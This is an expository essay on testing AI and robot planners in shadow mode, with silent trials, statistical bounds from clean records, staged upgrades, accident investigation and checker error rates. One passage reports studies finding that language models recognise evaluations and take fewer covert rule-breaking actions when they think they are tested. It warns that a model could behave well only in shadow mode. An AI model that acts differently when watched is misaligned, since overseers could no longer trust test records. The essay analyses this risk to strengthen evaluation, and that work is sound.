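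The order matters because each step can expose faults that the earlier ones can't. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, validation on outside data tests whether a model works for new patients and institutions. Silent evaluation also tests whether the inputs arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts make the model impractical. Only a study in which clinicians see the output can test whether it changes what they do. *High Time for Pathology AI* likewise states that silent running can suggest but not establish that pathologists would save time. In the warehouse, shadow records therefore can't show whether the planner would deliver more pallets per shift.

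The advice step suits systems that make slow decisions better than those that make fast ones. Nobody can evaluate ten speed commands a second, so the warehouse planner could advise only on slower choices, such as which aisle to take. That tests its route planning but provides little evidence about its braking. A team that skips the advice step has to learn more from limited live control, and should start that stage more cautiously.

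Some of the evidence must come from outside the shadow log. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires researchers to document stress tests on difficult inputs, such as images severely distorted by metal implants, before leaving shadow mode. The warehouse equivalent would be a smeared lens or a pallet wrapped in reflective film. A British hospital project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* used its shadow results to configure the software and prepare the safety case for introducing it.

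Before the trial starts, the team should write down its criteria for letting the planner take control. Otherwise, if the planner makes two unsafe proposals in the last week, people who have worked on it for a year are likely to find reasons not to count them.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the planner has made no unsafe proposal in n independent cases. If the true rate of unsafe proposals is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

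(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to a medical audience in their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* With 30,000 clean cases, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of unsafe proposals is 1 in 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the record can't show that. One unsafe proposal raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the team then needs about 47,000 cases to reach the same bound.

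At ten commands a second, the planner produces 30,000 commands in 50 minutes. That isn't enough to call it safe to 1 in 10,000, because successive commands come from nearly identical images and so aren't independent. If the planner fails to detect a pallet, it will probably keep missing it for five seconds and make 50 unsafe proposals from one error. For the same reason, 50 safe proposals on the way past a pallet are closer to one success than to 50.

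The team should therefore count encounters. An encounter might begin when a person, vehicle or obstacle comes within 5 metres of the robot's path and end when the robot has passed. A robot that has 12 encounters an hour has 96 in an eight-hour shift, so it needs 313 shifts to reach 30,000. At one shift a day, that takes more than ten months instead of 50 minutes.

Even encounters aren't fully independent, because those in one shift share the same lighting, map and people. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with

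effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of cases in a cluster and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 96 encounters per shift and a ρ of only 0.05, the 30,000 encounters are worth about 5,200, and the bound weakens to roughly 1 in 1,700. A log without unsafe proposals can't supply ρ, so engineers have to estimate it from something they can measure in every encounter, such as the distance to spare. The correction is rough, but ignoring it amounts to assuming that ρ is zero.

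Ten robots would collect the encounters in about a month. But they would share one planner and one building, so all ten could miss a fault that appears only in winter sunlight.

An overall count can also include too few examples of the situations that matter most. If only 40 of the 30,000 encounters involved a forklift reversing out of a side aisle, the bound for that situation is about 7 per cent. The team can collect more of these cases, stage them with a dummy load, or keep the planner out of aisles where forklifts reverse.

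Whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on the size of the fleet and on what happens after an unsafe proposal. If fifty robots each have 96 encounters per shift, the fleet has 4,800. At a true rate equal to the bound, one of the robots would propose something unsafe about every other shift. That may be tolerable when a reliable gate blocks the command and the robot is moving slowly. All these calculations assume that the checker recognises every unsafe proposal, and if it misses half, the bound doubles.

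### When the software or the site changes

The rule of three applies to one planner in one set of conditions. Suppose the team collects 24,000 clean encounters with version 4.2 of the planner, installs version 4.3, and collects 6,000 more. The total is still 30,000, but the bound of 1 in 10,000 holds only if the two versions are equally safe, which is not yet known. Based only on the 6,000 encounters with version 4.3, the bound for that version is 1 in 2,000.

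Frequent updates can keep a team from ever reaching its target. A robot that works 25 shifts a month has 2,400 encounters in that time. If a new version arrives every month, no version's own record can give a bound better than 1 in 800, however many years the trial lasts.

Engineers can recover some of the lost evidence by running the new version on the stored inputs. This works best with recordings that nobody used to improve the planner. If the engineers found a fault in the log and retrained the planner until the fault disappeared, a pass on the same recording shows only that they fixed that one case. They could set aside a fifth of the encounters and not use them until a release is ready. Six thousand such encounters give a bound of 1 in 2,000, though only for open-loop behaviour. Reusing the set weakens the evidence, because if the team tries ten versions on it and releases the one that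 passes, that version may have passed partly by luck.

Changing the checker affects the count less, because the team can run the new checker over the stored proposals and keep the count if it finds nothing unsafe.

A change of site is harder to make up for because there are no stored inputs from the new building. Thirty thousand clean encounters in a warehouse with wide aisles and matt floors give no statistical bound for one with narrow aisles and polished floors. Engineers may have good reasons to expect similar behaviour, but those reasons come from what they know about the planner and the buildings rather than from the records. After 1,000 clean encounters at the new site, the bound there is 3 in 1,000. It is sensible to shorten the sequence at a new site but keep the shadow step, because the faults there may be as ordinary as a camera mounted 5 centimetres lower.

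### Upgrading a simulated robot arm

Qin and colleagues tested a staged release of this kind on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. For each of the three skills, they prepared six good upgrades and eight faulty ones. The faulty versions changed the format of their inputs, requested wider permissions, behaved more erratically or made failures harder to recover from.

The study compared three ways of handling new versions. One system never upgraded, and another replaced the old version with each new one immediately. The governed system checked every candidate's interface, permissions, behaviour and recovery, then tested it in an isolated sandbox and in shadow, and activated it only if it passed. It then monitored the new version and could roll back to the old one. The main comparison covered six rounds of upgrades, repeated with 15 random seeds, the starting numbers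 that make simulation runs differ.

| Result in the last round | No upgrades | Direct upgrades | Governed upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Activated upgrades that led to unsafe behaviour | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Task attempts that broke or nearly broke a rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The 60 per cent figure has a standard deviation across runs of 49 percentage points, which is what results if every run scores either 0 or 100. So nine of the 15 runs almost certainly ended with an unsafe upgrade, and six didn't. The difference from the governed system is statistically significant (p = 0.003).

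None of the governed system's 15 independent runs ended with an unsafe upgrade, but with so few runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of one is still about 18 per cent. (The rule of three gives 20, which is slightly too high for a sample this small.) Counting all six rounds of every run separately would give a smaller upper bound, but the rounds aren't independent, because each starts from the version the previous one left in place.

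Compared with never upgrading, direct upgrades raised task success by 7.4 points and governed upgrades by only 1.9, about a quarter as much, although Qin and colleagues describe governed upgrading as keeping most of the benefit. The 5.5-point gap could still be chance (p = 0.094), and they estimate that they would need 25 to 30 runs to settle it. In a further experiment with stricter settings for robots near people, the checks stopped every faulty upgrade, but Qin and colleagues also report error rates of 54 to 64 per cent, which they label false acceptances. That label can't be right if every faulty upgrade was stopped, and the errors are probably good upgrades that the system refused.

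Shadow mode's contribution is harder to determine. In the results, the 40 per cent figure is a share of all the regressions (things the new version does worse than the old) that the sandbox and shadow mode detected between them, although the abstract could be read as meaning a share of those the sandbox missed. The counts in the results give a lower share, 34 per cent. In an average run, the sandbox found 48 regressions (24 cases of drift towards breaking a rule, 18 stalls and 6 recovery problems), and shadow mode added 25 (17 cases of rule drift and 8 of unstable retrying), for a total of 73. According to a caption, shadow mode also caught some stalls, but the caption does not give the number. Seven would bring shadow mode's share to 32 of 80, exactly 40 per cent, so the two figures may well be compatible.

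Neither percentage includes regressions that both stages missed. An appendix defines a more useful measure, the share of regressions appearing after activation that were already visible in shadow. The 40 per cent figure doesn't measure this, so a team can't use it to estimate how many undetected regressions remain.

Qin and colleagues also estimated that without the shadow stage, unsafe activations would rise from zero to 6.2 per cent while task success would fall by only half a point, so a team that tracked only success would hardly have noticed. They calculated this from the complete system's records instead of running the system without the shadow stage from the start. In one passage they report that a rerun confirmed the numbers to within 2 points, but in another they list the same rerun as future work.

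Someone has to compare versions as well as check commands, as a hypothetical example in the paper shows. A new grasping skill grips 40 per cent harder and omits an optional alignment check. It succeeds more often, and a command checker accepts every command because each stays below the force limit. But anomalies rise from 5 to 18 per cent of attempts, and the rollback procedure relied on the missing check. Engineers can find the fault only by comparing the new version's record with the old one's.

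The experiment supports staged release in general more than any particular threshold. Loosening the four compatibility thresholds by 10 per cent cut the share of faulty upgrades caught at the initial screening from 75 to 37.5 per cent, though later stages still prevented unsafe activations. The researchers planted the faults themselves, in the same categories that their checks looked for. The experiment ran entirely in simulation, so the "live" inputs in shadow mode were simulated too.

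### A silent trial that sent a model back

The kidney model from *The silent trial* shows how shadow results can change the decision about whether to use a system. Its score fell from 0.90 to 0.50 on live patients. It flagged all 523 of their kidney scans as obstructed, including the 387 that weren't, so it missed no obstructions but was useless for telling which scans showed one.

The team first suspected the different mix of ages and of left and right kidneys, but adding age and side to the model raised the score only to 0.51. They then found that the training images had been JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and that putting both through the same processing hadn't removed the difference. Saving the processed images as JPEGs and reloading them raised the score to 0.85. The change in image format had caused almost the whole failure, and nobody could have found this by testing on the original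 dataset.

The team retrained the model on the old and new data together, then tested it in another silent trial on 711 scans from 202 patients. The score was 0.91, but at the chosen threshold the model correctly cleared only 54 per cent of the unobstructed kidneys. By my arithmetic, about four in five of the kidneys it flagged were not obstructed. That may be acceptable, since the clinicians had set the threshold to avoid missed cases, but they couldn't have worked out the rate of false alarms from the score alone.

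The subgroup results illustrate the rule of three. The paper reports that the model found 100 per cent of obstructed kidneys in girls, with a confidence interval from 100 to 100 per cent, but the trial contained only six such scans. Even with no misses in six, the model could still be missing up to 39 per cent. For children with both kidneys swollen, the same result comes from a single obstructed kidney. The 711 scans also came from only 202 patients, many of whom had several, so the scans are not independent, like the robot's encounters in one shift.

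The trial checked its results against whether the child eventually had surgery. *AI as an intervention* describes this general approach, in which a silent trial measures something close to the outcome that matters, and other methods, above all randomised trials, have to show whether patients do better. There is still little evidence of that kind. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, which searched the literature up to February 2026, found 18 studies of clinical AI after development that met its criteria. Silent studies were one of five groups, and direct evidence from live use was limited and mostly from radiology in rich countries. Hospitals therefore have little evidence on how well a good silent result predicts a good live one.

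### Watching a runway and cooling a data centre

Air traffic services also test new tools alongside the system in use. In January 2019, the British provider NATS announced such a trial at Heathrow. The control tower is so tall that it can be in low cloud while the runway below is clear. Controllers then rely on radar and leave more time between arrivals, which reduces the airport's landing capacity by about a fifth, according to NATS. The tool used cameras and image recognition to detect when an aircraft had left the runway. NATS planned to test it on more than 50,000 arrivals without giving it any operational role.

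If the tool made no mistakes in 50,000 independent arrivals, the upper bound on its error rate would be 6 in 100,000. But controllers would need the tool most in low cloud. If only 2 per cent of the arrivals took place in such weather, the bound for those conditions would rest on 1,000 arrivals and would be 3 in 1,000. Those arrivals might also fall on a handful of foggy mornings, in which case they would be less independent and the bound would be weaker still.

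Google went further with its data-centre cooling, moving from advice to direct control. In 2016, its subsidiary DeepMind reported that a system of neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling at a live data centre by 40 per cent. The system recommended settings, which human operators carried out. In a 2018 post, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, DeepMind said that the software now set the controls itself, partly because operators had found it laborious to carry out the recommendations.

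Every five minutes, the software read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose the one that would save the most energy within its safety limits. It discarded actions whose outcome it couldn't predict with enough confidence. The data centre's own control system then checked the command against a separate list of limits, and operators could return to conventional control at any time. Savings grew from 12 per cent at the start to about 30 per cent after nine months. DeepMind had deliberately given the software narrower limits than it might have, which reduced the energy savings somewhat.

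These are the company's own figures. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo and colleagues later reported smaller savings in other buildings, about 9 and 13 per cent at two commercial sites.

In the advice stage, people carried out the recommendations, so Google's engineers could compare the building's response with the prediction. Shadow execution could not have allowed this comparison. Giving advice to operators suits cooling because the temperature changes slowly and an operator has minutes to reject a bad recommendation. It is less suited to a warehouse robot, which covers 360 metres in five minutes at 1.2 metres per second.

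### Why a clean record can mislead

A long, clean shadow record is only partial evidence that the planner is safe to drive. As the statistics above show, it supports only limited conclusions about rare events. It also lacks feedback, because the planner never had to deal with the results of its own commands.

The better an operator is at avoiding dangerous situations, the less the log shows about how the planner would handle them. Suppose the warehouse operator always waits 5 metres before a blind crossing when she hears a forklift. The planner, which has no microphone, might drive up to the crossing and meet the forklift at 1.5 metres. The log contains thousands of safe crossings but never that situation, because the operator waits whenever she hears a forklift. Engineers can look for such gaps by listing the combinations of speed and distance that the planner would reach in simulation and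 marking those that are rare or missing in the shadow log. They then have to test the missing ones on purpose.

The planner may also behave differently in shadow mode because the recent speeds and executed commands it receives come from the operator's smooth driving. If the network has learned to continue whatever the robot was doing, it will propose sensible commands like the operator's. In live control, this history would come from the planner's own driving, and its proposals might get worse. This can happen even if the network does not represent that it is being tested.

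Some language models appear to recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that this recognition affects behaviour. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they treated the situation as a test in their written reasoning.

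Both studies used language models working with text and software tools, so they are weak evidence about a network that turns camera images into speeds. They matter more for machines run by a general-purpose language model, like the AI operator in the simulated chemical plant. Such a model could easily recognise shadow mode, because a pump it orders to start never starts and its instructions may mention a trial. Engineers can remove the mention, but they can't make the pump respond without giving up the isolation. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, more hours in shadow mode will add more clean records without making them more informative.

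### What a bad record can rule out

Even a shadow record too weak to establish that a system is ready can show that it isn't. Suppose the team requires an unsafe rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 encounters, and the planner makes unsafe proposals in three of the first 1,000. A planner that met the requirement would have about a 1 in 6,500 chance of making unsafe proposals in three or more of those encounters. The team can stop after ten or eleven shifts, whereas confirming that the planner meets the requirement would take at least 313. The kidney trial was equally decisive with 150 patients.

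Most of the objections give more reason to doubt a good result than a bad one. If the planner fails while a careful operator keeps it out of difficult situations, it probably won't do better when it has to get out of them itself. If a model behaves better when it is being tested, an unsafe proposal in shadow mode is even more worrying.

Engineers should examine each bad result before counting it, because the checker may have been wrong, or the proposed command may be an artefact of shadow mode, like the violent acceleration from a controller whose integral term had wound up. They should also examine a sample of clean cases just as closely. If they review only the bad results, they will dismiss some failures without finding any that the checker missed.

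A planner that passes all these checks is ready for a limited trial with real control. At half a metre per second, the warehouse robot needs 0.40 metres to stop, including its margin. The team might begin at that speed in one closed aisle, with the enforcing gate on and the operator ready to take over. After 300 clean live encounters, the bound on the failure rate is still as high as 1 per cent, but these are the first encounters in which the planner's commands affect the situations it has to handle next.

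The first live encounters also show how well the shadow record predicted live driving. Suppose the checker rejected proposals in 2 of every 100 shadow encounters, and the gate then rejects commands in 9 of the first 100 live encounters at the same speed and in the same aisle. The shadow record was a poor predictor, even if nobody came close to being hurt. The team should then return control to the operator and find out why the rates differ.

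Returning control has to work as well. In the simulated arm experiments, Qin and colleagues disturbed upgraded skills with sensor noise, delays and unfamiliar objects, and rollback restored safe operation in only about 80 per cent of attempts. They expect rollback to be harder on a real arm, which can't jump back to an earlier position as a simulated one can. The warehouse team should rehearse the handback before the trial, with the robot moving and carrying a load, and keep the straight-line braking fallback available in case restoring the old version fails.

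## Using the records for investigation, training and correcting the checker

Shadow records are useful even if the planner never takes control. After an accident, investigators can look up what the planner proposed. Engineers can also search the records for situations the planner should learn from and for mistakes the checker made.

### An accident with an earlier braking proposal

Suppose the operator is driving the warehouse robot at 1.2 metres per second when a loaded trolley rolls out of a side aisle and stops 1.5 metres ahead. The planner proposes full braking almost at once. The robot follows the operator, who brakes later, and hits the trolley. Investigators have the camera frames, both sets of commands, the clock readings and the software versions, and can reconstruct this sequence:

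| Time | Event | Distance to the trolley |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The onboard camera captures the stationary trolley | 1.50 m |
| 0.25 s | The planner's braking would have taken effect | 1.20 m |
| 1.10 s | The operator's braking takes effect | 0.18 m |
| 1.27 s | The robot hits the trolley at 0.93 m/s | 0 m |

Investigators can establish from the records what the planner proposed, when, and from which images. They can confirm the proposal by running the same planner version on the stored frames.

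Whether earlier braking would have prevented the collision is a separate question, and investigators need a model of the robot to answer it. If the robot had braked at 1.6 metres per second squared from the 0.25-second mark, it would have stopped after 0.75 metres, half the distance available. With the heavy load described earlier, it would have needed 0.90 metres, still less than the distance available. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that earlier braking would have prevented a collision with a stationary trolley. If a person had been walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second and hadn't stopped, the two would have met after about 0.6 seconds, with the robot still moving at 0.66 metres per second. Simulated replay can test several ways the person might have reacted, but it can't establish which one would have happened.

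Investigators also need to say which hypothetical they mean. Supposing that the planner had been driving changes the whole shift, not just the second in which the robot would have carried out one braking command. The robot might then have passed the side aisle a minute before the trolley appeared.

A planner that often proposes braking when nothing is in the way will sometimes do so just before an accident by chance. If it proposes hard braking 60 times in an eight-hour shift, or once every eight minutes on average, a proposal shortly before a collision does not by itself show that the planner detected the danger. Investigators should count how often it proposed equally hard braking when the aisle was clear.

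The proposal is little help in judging whether the operator was at fault, because she never saw it. A fairer test is what a careful operator could have done with the same picture and the same delay. At 1.2 metres per second, with 1.1 seconds before braking begins, the robot needs 1.77 metres to stop, even without a safety margin. No operator could have stopped it in 1.5 metres at that speed and with that delay. At about 1.05 metres per second she could have just managed it, which suggests that the speed limit was a cause. If months of records had shown the planner proposing to brake much earlier than the operators did at this crossing, investigators might reasonably ask why the company hadn't lowered the limit.

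Displaying a system's intentions matters more when that system is driving. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, has asked Tesla about an alleged defect in Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance software, which drives under a human's supervision. The alleged defect includes failing to warn the driver adequately of the system's "intended driving responses" at signals, signs and lane markings. This complaint doesn't apply directly to a shadow planner, because its intended responses are never carried out.

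No well-known accident investigation or court case relied on a command from a system in shadow mode, though a less prominent one may have. The prominent Tesla cases concern software that was in use. Reuters' *Tesla's AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, published in May 2026, mentions a $243 million verdict, which Tesla has appealed, over a fatal Florida crash with Autopilot engaged.

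Recent crashes also show how much investigators may depend on the manufacturer. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) reports a fatal collision during a left turn. Tesla's data list the driver assistance as engaged, and Tesla holds the video. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another fatal crash, in which the data again list the system as engaged but contain redactions. A company with shadow records could publish only the cases in which its software would have braked. Investigators can guard against this by requesting the commands the software proposed before every crash in a fixed period.

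### Choosing situations to learn from

For training, engineers want examples of situations that the planner handles badly, which are rare in most driving. If a person needs ten minutes to label a ten-second clip, labelling every clip from an eight-hour shift takes 480 hours. Labelling only the 40 clips in which the planner and the operator disagreed most takes less than seven hours.

The software saves a clip when the two commands differ by more than a set amount. Labellers mark the people and objects in the clip and judge which responses were acceptable. Engineers then retrain the planner and return it to the robot in shadow mode, where it produces new disagreements.

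Some triggers don't need a human's command. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* suggests saving scenes in which one camera's detections don't match another's, a detected object suddenly disappears, or the software detects an obstacle ahead and doesn't try to avoid it. It also proposes small anomaly detectors trained on normal driving, which could catch events that no rule covers. According to *Are All Data Necessary?* (2025), hand-written selection rules adapt poorly to situations their designers didn't foresee and take considerable work to keep consistent across fleets.

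Some evidence suggests that careful selection helps. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) cites a planner trained on a selected 10 per cent of a dataset that performed as well as one trained on the full dataset and had fewer collisions. *CAPS* (2025) also found that prioritising rare and difficult examples made a learned planner more robust in closed loop. But both selected scenes by rarity or difficulty, not by disagreement with a driver, and *PAD* (2026) cautions that a complex scene isn't necessarily a useful one. A scene's value depends on what the planner still has to learn. Disagreement has an advantage here because it at least depends on the planner's own output.

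A fleet can also select records only from situations it has encountered. *Dash2Sim* (2026) makes this point about roadworks, where automated and driver-assisted cars have driven into wet concrete and failed to stop for human flaggers. It builds simulations from public dashcam videos, which cover more cities than any single fleet does, but the reconstructions are less accurate.

### What Tesla says and what others have confirmed

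Tesla is the best-known user of this method, but its stated reasons for using it have changed. *Tesla's new Autopilot will run in 'shadow mode'* (2016) reported the original aim, which was to collect statistics on false positives and false negatives to convince customers and regulators that the software was safe.

By 2025, the emphasis was on training data. In the conference talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), said that the fleet provides 500 years of driving, more than Tesla could store. Teslarati, a trade publication, gives this as a daily figure. He listed three ways to select useful data: explicit triggers, small neural networks that look for particular scenarios, and constant comparison of the model's predictions with what happened. Some of his examples came from cars that people were driving manually. Comparing predictions with what happened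 while a person drives closely resembles shadow mode, although he didn't use the term. However, "predictions" could include forecasts of other cars' movements as well as driving commands. He also warned that a model trained on human driving can look excellent in open loop and still drive badly.

*Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, June 2026) again describes searching the fleet's data for rare situations, but without the details. In one example, a car came too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. Tesla replayed the clip with newer software, which passed at a greater distance. Because the original software was in control until the driver intervened, the recording shows what its commands led to up to that point, which a shadow record can't show.

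Tesla's case for European approval also relies mainly on data from cars that its software was driving. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online summary of its evidence, lists eight studies, none of which is described as a shadow-mode study. They cover nearly 2 billion miles with FSD engaged in 2025, along with collision rates and tests in European cities. Tesla acknowledges that drivers choose when to engage the system and that its fleet-wide studies don't control for weather, traffic density or time of day, so the results aren't causal estimates. Shadow execution could reduce the bias from drivers' choices by running on the roads where people prefer to drive themselves, but it wouldn't show how often the software would have crashed there.

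Most of this comes from Tesla itself. Reuters interviewed nine former data labellers and a former self-driving engineer, who confirmed that staff review many clips from customers' cars, mark good and bad driving and pass problems to engineers. One team concentrated on near misses with pedestrians. Some clips showed drivers taking over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognise people in crosswalks. Reuters didn't see the videos, and the interviews mostly concern cars with FSD engaged. The interviews support Tesla's claim that it learns from its fleet, but they don't show how often its software compares unexecuted commands with a driver's, or whether that comparison finds the right scenes. No independent technical test of the comparison appears to be public.

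Tesla's safety statistics are also in dispute. Reuters found that the company had compared its own crashes in which airbags deployed with federal figures for all crashes in which a vehicle was towed, which inflated its apparent advantage by a factor of three. Senator Markey's office (2026) repeated the criticism in a letter to NHTSA. The criticism concerns FSD in use, so it is a reason for caution about Tesla's claims in general but not evidence against shadow mode.

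### Why disagreement doesn't show who was right

Elluswamy described a car that moved into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. This was sensible because the road was clear, but it could have been fatal on a bend. If a human driver did the same while a shadow planner proposed staying in the lane, the difference between their commands would be the same on a clear road as on a bend, so someone has to look at the road to decide which command was better.

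If a team always treats the operator's command as correct, it will also train the planner on her mistakes. Suppose her video freezes and she drives too close to a rack, while the planner proposes steering away. The software saves the clip because the commands differ, and training on it teaches the planner to steer towards the rack. Labellers should be able to mark the planner's command as better, both commands as acceptable, or neither as acceptable.

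Mistakes that the planner and the operator share never enter the collection. If both miss a low forklift blade, both commands are "continue" and the trigger doesn't fire.

The collection also overrepresents emergencies. If half the training clips contain hard braking, the planner may learn to brake hard far too often. Engineers can correct this by adding ordinary driving or giving the emergency clips less weight.

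### What to store when a shield replaces a command

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from rewards and penalties. If an enforcing gate replaces one of the program's commands with a safer one, engineers have to decide which of the two to record for training. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) explains why they should record the command the program chose.

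One system protects the control network of a simulated water-treatment plant by repeatedly changing network addresses to stop an attacker from mapping the plant. A learned policy proposes when and how to change them. A shield predicts each change's effect on the plant and, if the change might push a tank level or the water's acidity out of range, keeps the old addresses for another interval. The policy receives a penalty for the rejected proposal.

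Suppose the warehouse robot's planner chooses 1.2 metres per second, which had a probability of 0.3, while stopping had a probability of 0.1. The gate rejects the command, stops the robot and gives a penalty of 10. The record should contain 1.2 metres per second, its probability of 0.3 and the penalty, so that training makes that speed less likely in similar scenes. If the record contains "stop" with the same penalty, the planner learns to avoid stopping, which was the safe response.

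Storing the wrong command also upsets the mathematics. The training method in *BALLAST*, proximal policy optimization, uses the ratio

r = π_new(a) / π_old(a)

where a is the stored command, π_old(a) is its probability when the planner chose it, and π_new(a) is its probability now. Before any learning, r should be 1. If the software stores "stop" alongside the probability for 1.2 metres per second, r starts at 0.1/0.3, or 0.33.

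When *BALLAST* rejects an action because its sensors or its model of the plant may be faulty, it alerts an operator and discards the record rather than using it for training. The fault has nothing to do with the proposed action, so penalizing the planner for a dirty lens, for example, would train it on noise.

In shadow mode, the planner might propose 1.2 metres per second while the robot passes safely at the operator's commanded speed of 0.5. If the record links the safe result to the planner's proposal, training on that record teaches the planner that 1.2 was safe. The software should instead link the outcome to the executed command and store the proposal and its verdict separately. Engineers can still train the planner on the verdicts, provided they treat them as the checker's output and not as observed outcomes.

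### Missed hazards and false alarms

The checker makes a missed hazard when it accepts an unsafe proposal, and a false alarm when it rejects a safe one. Suppose 1 proposal in 10,000 is unsafe, and the checker catches 99 per cent of unsafe proposals but also rejects 1 per cent of safe ones. A million proposals, about three and a half shifts, then divide as follows:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
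|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 rejections, or about 1 in 100, are real hazards. In general, the share is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the proportion of proposals that are unsafe, s the proportion of those that the checker catches, and f the proportion of safe proposals that it rejects. Catching every hazard would hardly change the result, because the false alarms come from a group almost 10,000 times as large. Reducing f from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would make about half of the rejections real. Engineers can't simply loosen the limits to achieve this, however, since a looser checker usually misses more hazards.

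A checker with so many false alarms is still useful for finding hazards. About 1 in 100 rejected proposals is unsafe, compared with 1 in 10,000 of all proposals. But a team that treats every rejection as a planner error would overestimate the number of unsafe proposals about a hundredfold.

### Reviewing a sample

On a real robot nobody knows the true totals, so the team must estimate them from a sample. If reviewers examine 500 randomly chosen rejections and find 5 real hazards, that suggests about 100 hazards among all 10,098 rejections, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 30 to 230. Nearly all the other rejections were false alarms, so the team can estimate the false-alarm rate quite accurately.

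Reviewers can't tell from this sample, or from an archive that holds only rejections, how many hazards the checker missed. If they also examine 500 accepted proposals and find no hazard, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6 per cent of accepted proposals, or about 5,900 missed hazards. The checker might still have caught 99 per cent of the unsafe proposals or less than 2 per cent. To show that it catches at least half, the team would need to review about 30,000 accepted proposals and find no misses. At a minute each, those reviews would take 500 hours.

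Reviewers can find missed hazards faster by looking where they are likely, such as among accepted commands with only a few centimetres to spare, commands that a second checker rejected, and moments just before the operator braked hard. If reviewers examine a random tenth of the accepted commands with less than 5 centimetres to spare and find three hazards, they can estimate that the whole group contains 30. They still need some random cases from everywhere else, because a wrong map can also distort the calculated distances. Engineers can also test the checker with known unsafe commands, but this only measures how well it catches the kinds they thought of.

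Each case should again come from a separate encounter. Reviewers should judge the command before seeing the checker's verdict, because it might influence them. If they wrongly call 1 per cent of safe commands unsafe, 30,000 reviews will produce about 300 apparent misses, most of them false, so a second person should check each one.

Evidence of missed hazards often comes from outside the checker's own records. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether FSD's software had failed to detect poor visibility and warn drivers. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), crash reports prompted the investigation, which covered about 2.4 million vehicles. A search of the software's visibility warnings would not have found these cases, because the warnings were missing or inadequate. NHTSA closed this file in March 2026, but Reuters reported in May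 that the agency was still investigating at least nine incidents involving reduced visibility.

### What repeated rejections can reveal

Even false alarms are informative if they form a pattern. Suppose the checker normally rejects a proposal in 2 per cent of encounters, or about two of the 96 in a shift, and one robot suddenly has twelve rejections in a shift. If encounters were independent, this would have about a one in a million chance of happening. A common cause is much more likely, and the pattern can help investigators find it.

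| Pattern of rejections | Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| All robots, one place | Outdated map or a changed floor | Send someone to look |
| One robot, everywhere | Dirty or misaligned sensor | Drive another robot along the same route |
| Slow increase over weeks | Worn brakes or wheels | Measure the stopping distance |
| Sudden increase after an update | Fault in the planner or checker | Run the old version on the stored inputs |
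| Readings that contradict the robot's movement | Sensor fault or tampering | Compare with an independent sensor |

*BALLAST* separates some of these causes using the physical law that the change in a tank's volume must equal the inflow minus the outflow. If the inlet valve lets in 2.5 cubic metres an hour and the pump removes 1.8, the tank should gain 0.7 an hour. If the level sensor reports no change, the discrepancy of 0.7 exceeds the limit of 0.35, and if the plant model also matches the sensor, the software treats the readings as manipulated. If the model and the sensors suddenly diverge while the flows still add up, the software flags the model as the suspected cause. If the same gap develops over weeks, it requests maintenance.

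Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues report that these checks reduced the success rate of attacks that corrupt the model's training data from 78.5 to 12.1 per cent. The figures are probably approximate, since 100 yes-or-no trials can only produce whole percentages. The checks also can't catch an attacker who alters the readings and the command log together so that the flows still add up.

A warehouse robot can use its history in a similar way. Wang, Tok and colleagues (2020), in *Securing Autonomous Service Robots through Fuzzing, Detection, and Mitigation*, fed a cleaning robot false distance readings that rose as it approached a wall, as if the wall were moving away. The control program accepted these readings as plausible, and the robot kept driving. Their detection method compares such readings with a stored record of obstacles, because a wall that was there yesterday is unlikely to have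 moved. But someone may have moved a rack overnight, in which case correct readings will also disagree with the record. The team needs a second sensor or a person on site to tell whether the readings are false or the record is out of date.

A test for tampering can also raise too many false alarms. *BALLAST* varies the time between address changes so that attackers can't predict them. Its designers considered rejecting any sequence of ten intervals with a correlation above 0.1, but calculated that this would reject about three-quarters of truly random sequences. Instead, they check the intervals afterwards, 200 at a time.

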